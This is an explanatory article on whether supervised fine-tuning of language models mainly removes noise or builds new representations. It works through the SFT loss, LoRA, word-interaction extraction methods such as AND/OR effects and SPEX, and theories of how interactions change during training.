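# Whether supervised fine-tuning of language models mainly removes noise or learns reliable new representations

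## What supervised fine-tuning does and what is in dispute

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, and to adapt a general model to a narrow job. Researchers disagree about what SFT does inside the model. Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about how well it works for large models. To explain the conflict, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that SFT briefly removes unreliable patterns and then mostly overfits. Other researchers think it draws out abilities the model already has, or that it builds something the model lacked.

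Suppose someone wants a chat model to label the emotion in online comments. The prompt contains a comment, such as "Third replacement and it's broken again, great job", and the correct answer is one word from a fixed list, in this case "annoyance". The public dataset GoEmotions contains about 58,000 Reddit comments labeled this way, with 27 emotions plus "neutral". The model can probably do the task acceptably before fine-tuning and will probably do it better afterward. The question is what fine-tuning changed in the model.

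### From next-token prediction to the SFT loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, so that the model assigns high probability to text from a very large collection.

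SFT uses the same kind of loss on different text, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, explains. The main change is that only the answer counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its answer, $y_t$ the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the answer tokens before it, and $\theta$ the weights. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer tokens, summed over the training examples. If the model gives "annoyance" a probability of 0.2, that token adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds about 0.22.

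The model still reads the prompt tokens, but they don't count towards the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that training on them wastes signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. For a labelling task, this leaves about two tokens per example to train on, the label and an end-of-text marker, according to *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026).

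Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "annoyance" lowers the total probability of the other answers. The formula does not specify how this happens. Training could strengthen a link between "broken again" and "annoyance", weaken a link between "great job" and "admiration", or create a sarcasm detector that the model never had, though this last possibility is unlikely for a modern chat model. Any of these changes could lower the loss by the same amount, so a falling loss does not settle the dispute.

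### Steps, epochs, LoRA and overfitting

At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, and moves all the trainable weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one pass through the training data. With 58,000 comments and batches of 64, an epoch takes a little over 900 steps, and thirty epochs take about 27,000. The difference between steps and epochs matters when comparing studies, because a thousand steps can cover each example once or dozens of times, depending on the size of the dataset.

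SFT also updates the model in smaller steps than pretraining does. According to Lambert, the SFT learning rate, which scales each step, is typically 10 to 100 times lower than the pretraining rate. OLMo 2, an open model family, used a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Many studies use a cheaper method, LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains an addition to it:

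$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A rank-8 addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 65,536 numbers and leaves the matrix's own entries, about 16.8 million, frozen. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

LoRA can remove old behaviour as well as add new behaviour. It leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged, but the product $BA$ added to them can cancel part of $W_0$, so the tuned model can lose a pattern. The low rank limits how many independent directions each matrix can change in, but the change can still remove, amplify or create patterns.

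To tell learning from memorising, researchers keep some examples out of training. The training loss is measured on the examples the model trains on, and the test loss on the held-out ones. Both usually fall at first. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting, which means it is picking up details of the training examples that do not carry over to others. Early stopping means ending the run around the point where the test loss starts to rise.

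Two complications recur in this literature. The first is that test loss and accuracy don't always change together. If a model already mislabels a comment and further training lowers the right label's probability from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss on that comment doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but accuracy does not change. The second is that held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test loss will not reveal whether the model relies on a pattern specific to that source, called a shortcut or "spurious feature". For example, if annoyed commenters on one forum happen to mention a certain delivery company, a model that links the company's name to annoyance will do well on held-out comments from that forum and badly elsewhere.

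### Which model the training starts from

A base model has had only pretraining. An instruction-tuned model has also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, often with later stages that train on human preferences or on rewards for correct answers. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with unrelated facts and stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two concise sentences.

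This prior training can be extensive. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how Olmo 3, another open model family, was trained. The main pretraining run used about 6 trillion tokens. The SFT stage for the Instruct version used about 2.2 million examples and started from a model that had already been through a different SFT stage.

The chat model in the emotion example is already instruction-tuned, so fine-tuning it on labelled comments is a second round of SFT. The model already answers when asked and stops when finished, and the measurements begin too late to show how the first round produced that behaviour. A finding that the second round builds little would therefore not show that the same is true of the first.

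This is easy to miss because researchers also use "base model" loosely for whatever model a study starts from. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), for example, uses it for Gemma 3 1B IT, where "IT" stands for instruction-tuned.

### What "representation" can mean

When one researcher reports that SFT learned no new representations and another reports that it did, they may be talking about different objects.

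In one usage, a representation is an input pattern on which the output depends. For example, if "broken" and "again" together raise the score for "annoyance" by more than the sum of their separate effects, the model has a pattern involving that pair. Researchers can find such patterns without looking inside the network by hiding words in various combinations and recording how the output changes.

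Other researchers mean a direction in the activations. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes, a model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the text. That state is a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. A property such as sarcasm may correspond to a direction in the space, so that sarcastic comments lie further along it than sincere ones. Models appear to represent more such features than they have dimensions. Chopra separates them with a sparse autoencoder, another network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

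A circuit is a group of the model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. For example, one component might detect praise, another a complaint, and a third might combine the two and push the answer toward annoyance. Describing a circuit means explaining how the model does the computation, not just showing that the model contains some information.

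Whether fine-tuning has produced a new representation can depend on how representations are measured. Laubrock distinguishes between what a model represents and how it uses that representation to produce an answer. For example, a chat model might have a clear internal direction for sarcasm but not use it when labeling emotions, until fine-tuning connects the two. Measured by input patterns, the result is new because "great job" now counts toward annoyance when it follows a complaint, but measured by directions it is not, because the sarcasm direction already existed. Someone studying circuits would find a new connection between existing parts and could reasonably describe the result either way. Much of the apparent disagreement about SFT may come from these differences in measurement, though probably not all of it.

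### Three different things called noise

The word "noise" has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues use it for unreliable input patterns. For example, a model might give some weight to "third", "and", "it's" and "job" appearing together in a comment, though no one would expect that combination to be a useful signal in the next comment. Such patterns push the answer up in some cases and down in others, and a different model trained on the same task may not have them.

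Noise can also refer to components of the weights. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, ordered by how strongly each one acts. Some of them may be useless or even harm the model's performance. Researchers can test this by deleting a few and checking whether the model works as well or better.

The training data also contains uninformative tokens. If every answer in the emotion dataset read "The emotion in this comment is annoyance", six of the seven words would be the same in every example. The model would soon predict those words with near certainty, and further training on them would teach it nothing more about emotion. Masking the prompt is already a crude way to filter out such tokens.

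Evidence about one kind of noise does not apply to another without further argument. An unreliable input pattern can arise from large, useful weight components acting together, and deleting components would not cleanly remove such a pattern. Filtering uninformative tokens out of the data changes what the model trains on, regardless of which patterns the model already contained. To interpret a result such as "SFT removes noise" or "removing noise helps", readers therefore need to know which kind of noise was removed.

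### The three views

According to the denoising view, the chat model already has sensible links between wording and emotion, mixed with many accidental, unreliable ones, and fine-tuning helps mainly by removing the accidental ones. If this is right, most of the useful change should come early. The links that disappear should be ones that other models don't share, and nearly all the links the finished model relies on should predate the training. Longer runs and bigger datasets should add little and may do harm.

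The elicitation view is older and more widely held. Its best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which, as Laubrock recounts, Zhou and colleagues formulated in 2023. It holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format and a style. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask whether the untuned model could have produced a behaviour in practice, within a limited budget of attempts. They set this limit because a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. They count training that only makes such behaviour more reliable as elicitation. If the elicitation view is right, fine-tuning on a small number of examples should produce much of the improvement, and a well-chosen prompt or many sampled answers should get much of the same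 performance out of the untuned model. The model's internal features should mostly survive fine-tuning, and attempts to teach it things absent from pretraining should work slowly or poorly.

On the new-structure view, fine-tuning builds features, circuits or knowledge that the pretrained model lacked. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position, arguing that SFT encodes new information by the same process as pretraining and that the critical difference is the scale of the data. If the new-structure view is right, a fine-tuned model should contain components with no counterpart in the original, and it should be able to use newly taught facts in settings the training examples did not cover. More data should keep helping as long as it contains something new.

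A better score after training is compatible with any of the three. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, because the model fails the task in either case. Both can improve with more data. Telling them apart requires also measuring either the model's internals or how much information the training had to supply.

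The views can each be partly true, and plausibly are in the emotion example. Fine-tuning may remove an accidental link between "job" and "neutral". It may make the model more consistent at using its existing ability to recognize sarcasm when it chooses a label. It may also teach the model where these particular annotators drew the line between annoyance and anger, a convention it could not have learned beforehand. Denoising and elicitation overlap in particular, because removing a misleading bias toward "admiration" leaves more probability for the answer the model already tended toward.

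How much SFT removes noise and how much it teaches new representations may well depend on the starting model, the data and the length of training. Lambert, who is sympathetic to the elicitation view, expects it to hold for light training recipes but not for the compute-heavy ones now used on leading models, though that judgment covers reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The denoising and new-structure views conflict most clearly over long training runs. Under the denoising view, whatever appears late in a run is mostly overfitting, while under the new-structure view, the slower and more valuable learning may happen then.

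## Splitting a model's output into word patterns

To test the denoising view, researchers need to list the patterns a model relies on before fine-tuning and again afterwards. Zhang and colleagues build these lists by masking the words of a prompt in every possible combination and dividing the model's score for the right answer among sets of words. A set's share is its interaction effect. Examples with two words can be worked out by hand, and they show which parts are arithmetic and which are findings about language models.

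### From a prompt to a table of scores

The score is the log-odds of the correct token:

$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A probability of 0.5 scores 0, a probability of 0.73 scores 1, and a probability of 0.95 scores 3. Zhang and colleagues define the score of a longer answer as the sum of its tokens' log-odds, but their experiments use only the first token. Scoring only the first token loses little information when the answer is a one-word emotion label, but it measures only how a paragraph-long answer begins.

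Whether two words interact depends on the scale used to score the model's output. Suppose the log-odds are 0 with neither word, 2 with either word alone, and 4 with both. The words don't interact on this scale because their effects add. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. On this scale the words do interact, because each adds 0.38 alone but only 0.10 when the other is already present.

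To mask a word, the software replaces its embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) with a baseline vector meant to carry no information. The method assumes that a model's behaviour on these masked prompts is informative about its behaviour on the full prompt.

A set of $n$ words has $2^n$ combinations of visible and masked words, and each combination needs its own run of the model. The eight-word comment "Third replacement and it's broken again, great job" needs 256 runs. Ten words need 1,024 and twenty need over a million. Researchers therefore choose up to about ten words from the prompt and vary only those. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to capture what drives a prediction, and that processing one input takes 30 to 50 seconds. Words outside the chosen set never vary, so no pattern involving them can appear on the list.

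### AND effects and OR effects

Write $v(T)$ for the score when only the words in $T$ are visible. The AND effect of a set of words $S$ is

$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The economist John Harsanyi used this quantity in 1963 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among groups of players, and researchers still call it the Harsanyi dividend. The Möbius transform converts a whole table of scores into these effects. The signs alternate so that each set's effect includes only what its smaller subsets don't account for. For three words, the formula takes the score with all three visible, subtracts the scores of the three pairs, adds back the three single-word scores and subtracts the score with everything masked.

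Suppose the score for "annoyance" is 0 when both "broken" and "again" are masked, 1 when only "broken" is visible, 0 when only "again" is visible, and 3 when both are visible. The AND effect of "broken" is $1-0=1$, and that of "again" is $0-0=0$. The pair's effect is $3-1-0+0=2$. "Again" contributes nothing alone but adds 2 when "broken" is also visible.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, give a real example from a small language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative effect, but the two together add a strongly positive one. Masking "never" removes the pair's positive effect along with the word's own negative one, and the score falls from 0.98 to −0.96.

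AND effects are clumsy when either of two words would do. Suppose "replacement" and "broken" both reveal that a product failed, and the score is 0 with both masked but 2 with either or both visible. The single-word AND effects are 2 and 2, and the pair's is $2-2-2+0=-2$. That −2 only corrects for counting the same evidence twice. An OR interaction, which is present when any of its words is visible, describes the case better:

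$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T)$$

$N$ is the full set of chosen words, so in $N\setminus T$ the words in $T$ are masked and the others are visible. This is the AND formula with masked and visible swapped and the sign reversed. The formula gives the pair an effect of $-(2-2-2+0)=2$ and each single word an effect of $2-2=0$.

| Scores (none, first, second, both) | AND effects (first, second, pair) | OR effects (first, second, pair) |
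|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 2, −2 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, −2 | 0, 0, 2 |

Using the wrong type of effect makes the description much longer as the number of words grows. A single OR over $m$ words takes $2^m-1$ AND effects to express, which is 1,023 for ten words, and their signs alternate with the number of words in each effect. A model that follows one simple rule could therefore seem to have many complicated patterns that cancel each other out if we looked only at its AND effects.

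### Choosing between descriptions

Both columns of the table describe the same outputs perfectly. So would countless mixtures of the two. To form a mixture, researchers split each score into two parts:

$$v(T)=\left[\tfrac12 v(T)+\gamma_T\right]+\left[\tfrac12 v(T)-\gamma_T\right]$$

They compute AND effects from the first bracket and OR effects from the second. Any value of $\gamma_T$ works because it cancels in the sum. For ten words, the model's outputs therefore leave 1,024 values of $\gamma_T$ undetermined.

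Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions*, propose choosing the mixture with the smallest total effect size:

$$\min_{\{\gamma_T\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\left(|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}(S)|\right)$$

A penalty on absolute values tends to push many effects to exactly zero. In the "replacement" and "broken" example, the penalty is $2+2+2=6$ for the AND description and 2 for the OR description. In the "broken" and "again" example, it is 3 for AND and 7 for OR. No mixture of the two can have a penalty below 2 in the first example or 3 in the second, because the effects must add up to the full score when every word is visible.

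Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, justify the preference for short descriptions by Occam's razor, but they also found that this preference does not lead to a single description. For one sentence and one sentiment model, they ran the optimisation twice, from different starting values of $\gamma$. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run, and only 21% overlapped.

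They attribute this to separate local minima with similar losses. That can't be quite right, because a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. More likely, the two runs reached different but equally short descriptions, or stopped too early. Either way, the disagreement comes from the extraction, since the model and the sentence were the same both times.

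This problem affects any comparison between lists, whether they come from two models or from two stages of one model's training, because some of the differences may come from the extraction. Chen and colleagues address it by extracting interactions from several models jointly. For each set of words, their loss mainly penalises the strongest effect among the models, so once one model has an interaction, the loss increases little if the others have it too. Joint extraction raised the overlap between models, partly because the loss is designed to favour shared interactions. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues describe for their fine-tuning study minimises the single-model loss instead.

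Two more settings affect the list. The first is how far the algorithm may adjust each score to account for small irregularities in the outputs, which the alternating sum magnifies in large sets. Zhang and colleagues allow up to 1% of the gap between the fully visible and fully masked scores, and Chen and colleagues allow up to 2%. The second is the threshold for counting an interaction as salient. Chen and colleagues use 5% of the largest effect in the same input, while Zhang and colleagues give no value. Under a relative threshold, an interaction whose effect stays the same can still drop off the list if the largest effect grows enough.

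### Why a perfect match proves little

A model's score on a masked input equals its score with everything masked plus the effects of all the interactions present in that input. Papers in this line of work call this the universal matching property, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that interactions faithfully describe what a model does.

The property holds for any function whatever. For AND effects, substitute the definition into the sum over all subsets of a visible set $S$. A smaller set $L$ that is missing $k$ of the words in $S$ then has its score $v(L)$ multiplied by

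$$\sum_{m=0}^{k}(-1)^m\binom{k}{m}=(1-1)^k=0$$

Every score cancels except $v(S)$. The argument for OR effects is similar. Neither argument relies on any property of language or neural networks, so the match would also hold for a table of 1,024 random numbers. Chen and colleagues point out that it also holds for any choice of $\gamma$, including one from a failed optimisation. They accept that matching does not ultimately guarantee faithfulness.

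Zhang and colleagues also check the match on real models and find errors close to zero. If their sums include every effect, the algebra and the 1% allowance guarantee that result. The check is informative only if the sums leave out the weak effects, and it is unclear from their description whether they do.

The claim that a short list of interactions is enough could turn out to be false. A random table of scores would need about as many interactions as it has entries, so if a few dozen nearly reproduce a model's 1,024 scores, that reflects a property of the model.

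### How short the list is

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that the list of AND interactions must be fairly short under three conditions:

1. The model has no interactions above some order $M$.
2. On average, the score rises as more words become visible.
3. The score does not collapse when words are masked. If $\bar u_k$ is the average gain over the fully masked score with $k$ words visible, then $\bar u_{k'}\ge (k'/k)^p\,\bar u_k$ for any smaller number $k'$ and some constant $p$.

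With $p=1$, showing half the words preserves at least half of the average gain. With $p=2$, it preserves at least a quarter. Ren and colleagues measured $p$ at about 0.9 to 1.5 in three language models. The number of salient interactions of a given order then grows at most like

$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta|}$$

where $\tau$ is the salience threshold, $\delta$ a correction term, and $\eta$ the share of that order's total effect that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. A later paper, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), gives the simpler form $n^\kappa/\tau$, with $\kappa$ between 0.9 and 1.2 in practice.

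When the effects of an order nearly cancel, $\eta$ approaches zero, and because $\eta$ is in the denominator, the theorem allows many more interactions. Zhang and colleagues use mutual cancellation as one sign of noise, so the guarantee is weakest for the kind of pattern their conclusion depends on.

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition, depending on the model. Out of 1,024 possible AND interactions, the models had about 29, 51 and 30 salient ones on average, well below the theorem's limits of about 198, 293 and 184. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for the model that averaged 29. Sentences that did not meet the second condition had more salient interactions, but still only about 43 to 80.

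Some functions can't be reduced to a short list of patterns. Ren and colleagues' examples include a score that depends on whether the number of visible words is odd or even, a score with random noise, and an OR over many inputs, such as an image model that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. They attribute short lists more to the task than to the network's design, because most real tasks favour models that still work when part of the input is missing.

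Zhang and colleagues report that an input typically has 50 to 150 salient AND and OR interactions. Whether that is sparse depends on the number of words. Ten words allow 2,048 interactions of the two types combined, but the optimisation can always set at least half of them to zero, for any function. That leaves at most 1,024, of which 100 is a small fraction. For the eight-word comment the corresponding number is 256, so a list of 150 would hardly be sparse.

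Counting salient effects also doesn't show how much the discarded ones add up to. Kang and colleagues tested this more directly by computing every AND effect for three trained models with about 20 inputs each, one for diagnosing breast cancer, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. A few thousand effects, out of about a million, reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. This result, from a different research group, supports sparsity. It also suggests that a near-complete description can require far more than 150 interactions when the input has 20 parts.

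### Longer inputs: SPEX and ProxySPEX

Real prompts have hundreds of words, and an arbitrary function requires all $2^n$ runs. Kang and colleagues showed in theory that if only $K$ effects matter, a well-chosen set of masks can find them with a number of runs roughly proportional to $Kn$. Their method worked poorly in practice because AND effects amplify small errors in the outputs.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this by searching for parity terms first. A parity term adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on whether an even or odd number of its words is visible. Each term is an average over all the masked outputs, so small errors stay small. SPEX applies masks in groups, so that each measurement mixes many terms but usually only one large one. It then shifts the masks and records which measurements change sign. The pattern of sign changes identifies the words in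 the large term, much as an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message. The algorithm subtracts that term and repeats. A formula converts the results into AND effects:

$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)$$

where $F(T)$ is the size of the parity term for the set $T$.

At its most thorough setting, SPEX uses about 16,000 runs for 8 to 11 inputs and about 43,000 for 1,000 to 2,000 inputs. Trying all 1,024 combinations of ten words takes fewer runs than SPEX, but SPEX makes the analysis feasible for a thousand words, where trying every combination is impossible.

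The SPEX experiments measured how much of the variation in a model's output the recovered terms predicted under new random masks. They covered a small sentiment classifier and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions from the DROP and HotpotQA datasets. For comparison, the last column gives the best result from methods that score each input separately.

| Task | Inputs | Terms found | Variation explained by SPEX | Best single-input method |
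|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions matter, since SPEX outperforms the single-input methods in every row. But on the generative model, which is closer to the ones in the fine-tuning study, short lists often left 40% or more of the variation unexplained. SPEX may have missed terms that would explain part of this remainder. These experiments also scored the whole answer instead of its first token. A short list of parity terms can also become a longer list of AND effects, because one parity term over four words contributes to the AND effect of every subset of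 those words.

Some of the interactions found this way are easy to interpret. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction joined the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found an interaction among four words (both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever") that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

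Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They found that strong interactions among many inputs usually come with strong interactions among fewer of the same inputs. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when one input was removed from the strongest terms, more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the strongest. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX trains such trees to imitate the model on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the parity terms from them. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The trees did badly in simulations where interactions among many inputs came without interactions among fewer of the same inputs.

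Zhang and colleagues mention both methods as ways to handle longer inputs, though their algorithm goes through every subset of the chosen words. Switching would take some extra work. Butler and colleagues give formulas for turning parity terms into a list of AND effects or OR effects, but not into the sparsest mixture of the two, which the fine-tuning study tracks.

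## How word patterns come and go when a network is trained from scratch

Researchers can extract a list of interactions at any point in a network's training and track how it changes. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this for networks trained from scratch, meaning from random weights, two years before it published its fine-tuning study. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* first reported the pattern, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a mathematical theory in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. In both papers, training first removes complicated interactions and later adds new ones. Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim about fine-tuning, so it matters which parts of the earlier finding depend on starting from random weights.

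### The two phases

The 2024 experiments covered three kinds of data:

| Data | Datasets | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images | MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), CUB-200-2011 (birds), Tiny-ImageNet (everyday objects) | LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 |
| Text | SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | BERT-Tiny, BERT-Medium |
| 3D point clouds | ShapeNet (object shapes) | DGCNN |

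For each input, the researchers chose ten words, image patches or clusters of points and computed the interactions among them. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in the middle orders, with little in the low or high orders. In the first phase, the middle- and high-order interactions weakened and the low-order ones strengthened, until the networks relied almost entirely on the simplest interactions. In the second phase, the networks gradually added interactions of increasingly high order. The gap between training loss and test loss stayed small during the first phase and widened soon after the second began.

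The phases match the loss gap partly by definition, because the researchers placed the boundary between phases at the epoch where the gap started to widen. They did observe that most networks had only the lowest-order interactions just before that epoch, which is still a striking regularity across such different networks.

It is less clear how much the first phase removes, because some interactions may stop being counted without getting weaker. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient if its effect exceeds 3% of the average difference between the fully visible and fully masked scores. An untrained network's score hardly responds to the input, so this threshold starts very low and rises as the network becomes confident. If the average difference grows from 0.1 to 5, the threshold grows from 0.003 to 0.15, and an unchanged interaction with an effect of 0.05 no longer counts as salient.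 Ren and colleagues also rescale the strengths at each epoch, so their plots show how strength is distributed among the orders but not the total strength.

They also strengthened the second phase to make overfitting easier to see, by giving random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5% in the bird dataset. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them.

### What pure noise looks like

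An untrained network knows nothing about the task, so its interactions are a natural example of noise. Ren and colleagues work out what noise does to the AND effects. Suppose each masked output contains independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The AND effect of $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ of these outputs. Variances add whether the outputs themselves are added or subtracted, so the noise in the effect has variance

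$$\operatorname{Var}[\Delta I_k]=2^k\sigma^2$$

and a typical size of $2^{k/2}\sigma$. A single-word effect combines two outputs, and a six-word effect combines 64. The number of possible sets also varies with the order. For ten words, with sizes in units of $\sigma$:

| Order $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
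| Typical size of one effect | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 | 22.6 | 32 |
| Product | 14 | 90 | 339 | 840 | 1,426 | **1,680** | 1,358 | 720 | 226 | 32 |

The total peaks at order six. Orders five to seven account for about two thirds of it, and orders one and two for less than 2%.

Amplification makes the expected absolute effects add up to about $5{,}400\sigma$, so noise of only 0.01 in the log-odds would produce absolute effects totalling about 54. The signed effects nearly all cancel, because they must add up to the difference between the fully visible and fully masked outputs. For pure noise, that difference is typically about $1.1\sigma$.

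*Two-Phase Dynamics* makes a different assumption, that noise effects have the same variance at every order. Only the number of sets then matters, and the peak falls at order five. The two assumptions turn out to be special cases of one formula. Masked versions of the same input resemble each other, so their noise is probably correlated. If the correlation between two outputs is $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of words visible in one but masked in the other, the variance becomes

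$$[2(1-\rho)]^k\sigma^2$$

Setting $\rho=0$ gives the result of Ren and colleagues, and $\rho=\tfrac12$ gives equal variances. With $\rho=0.9$ the peak drops to order three. A salience threshold raises the peak order, because it discards the small low-order effects first. With independent noise and a threshold of $10\sigma$, the peak is at order seven.

Noise should therefore produce a hump somewhere in the middle, but the hump's exact position is weak evidence for or against noise. Anything that spreads its strength evenly over the possible sets of words will also produce a hump, because there are 252 sets of five words and only ten single words.

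### Learning as regression under shrinking noise

To explain why simple interactions come first, Ren and colleagues start from the finished network and work backwards. They cover AND effects only, since an OR effect is an AND effect with masked and visible swapped. Let $w^*_T$ be the finished network's effect for the set $T$. Its output when only the words in $S$ are visible is then

$$y_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}w^*_T$$

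They treat the network at an earlier stage as the best reproduction of these outputs under noise. Each interaction should switch fully on when all its words are visible and fully off otherwise. During training, the theory assumes, each switch is unreliable, with a noise variance of $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^2$ shrinks as training proceeds. Averaged over the noise, their loss is equivalent to

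$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big(y_S-\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T\Big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_{T\subseteq N}2^{|T|}w_T^2$$

The first term rewards matching the finished network's outputs. The second penalises large effects, and the penalty doubles with every word in the set, so a six-word interaction costs 32 times as much as a single-word interaction of the same size. The minimum has a closed form:

$$\hat w=(J^\top J+2^nD)^{-1}J^\top J\,w^*$$

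$J$ has a row for each masked input and a column for each set. An entry is 1 if all the set's words are visible in that input and 0 otherwise. $D$ is diagonal, with entries $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$.

High-order interactions are penalized more heavily than low-order ones, and they explain less, because a single word is visible in half of the masked inputs while all the words of a six-word set are visible in only one in 64. When $\sigma^2$ is large, the best balance between fit and penalty uses mostly low-order interactions. As $\sigma^2$ falls, the penalty shrinks and the solution can use higher orders, and at $\sigma^2=0$ it is exactly $w^*$.

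The "broken" and "again" example from the previous section is small enough to solve. The last row holds the finished network's effects, and the rows above it show what the formula gives for earlier stages:

| $\sigma^2$ | "broken" | "again" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.025 | 1.24 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| 0.0025 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The network learns the pair last, as expected. More surprisingly, "again" has an effect partway through training that is gone by the end. It provides part of the pair's effect while the pair is still too hard to learn. So even in this theory, an interaction can appear and disappear without being noise in any ordinary sense.

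For larger numbers of words, Ren and colleagues compare how strongly the formula lets through interactions of neighbouring orders. It always lets the lower order through more strongly, but this advantage shrinks as $\sigma^2$ falls. They check this numerically for several values of $n$ but don't prove it in general.

### What the theory leaves open

Ren and colleagues compared the formula with real networks and found a close match in the second phase. But they took $w^*$ from the finished network and chose the best-fitting $\sigma^2$ for each epoch. The match still supports the general form of the theory, because one adjustable number can't fit an arbitrary distribution over ten orders. It doesn't show that the theory can predict when changes happen during training, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between $\sigma^2$ and training time is unclear.

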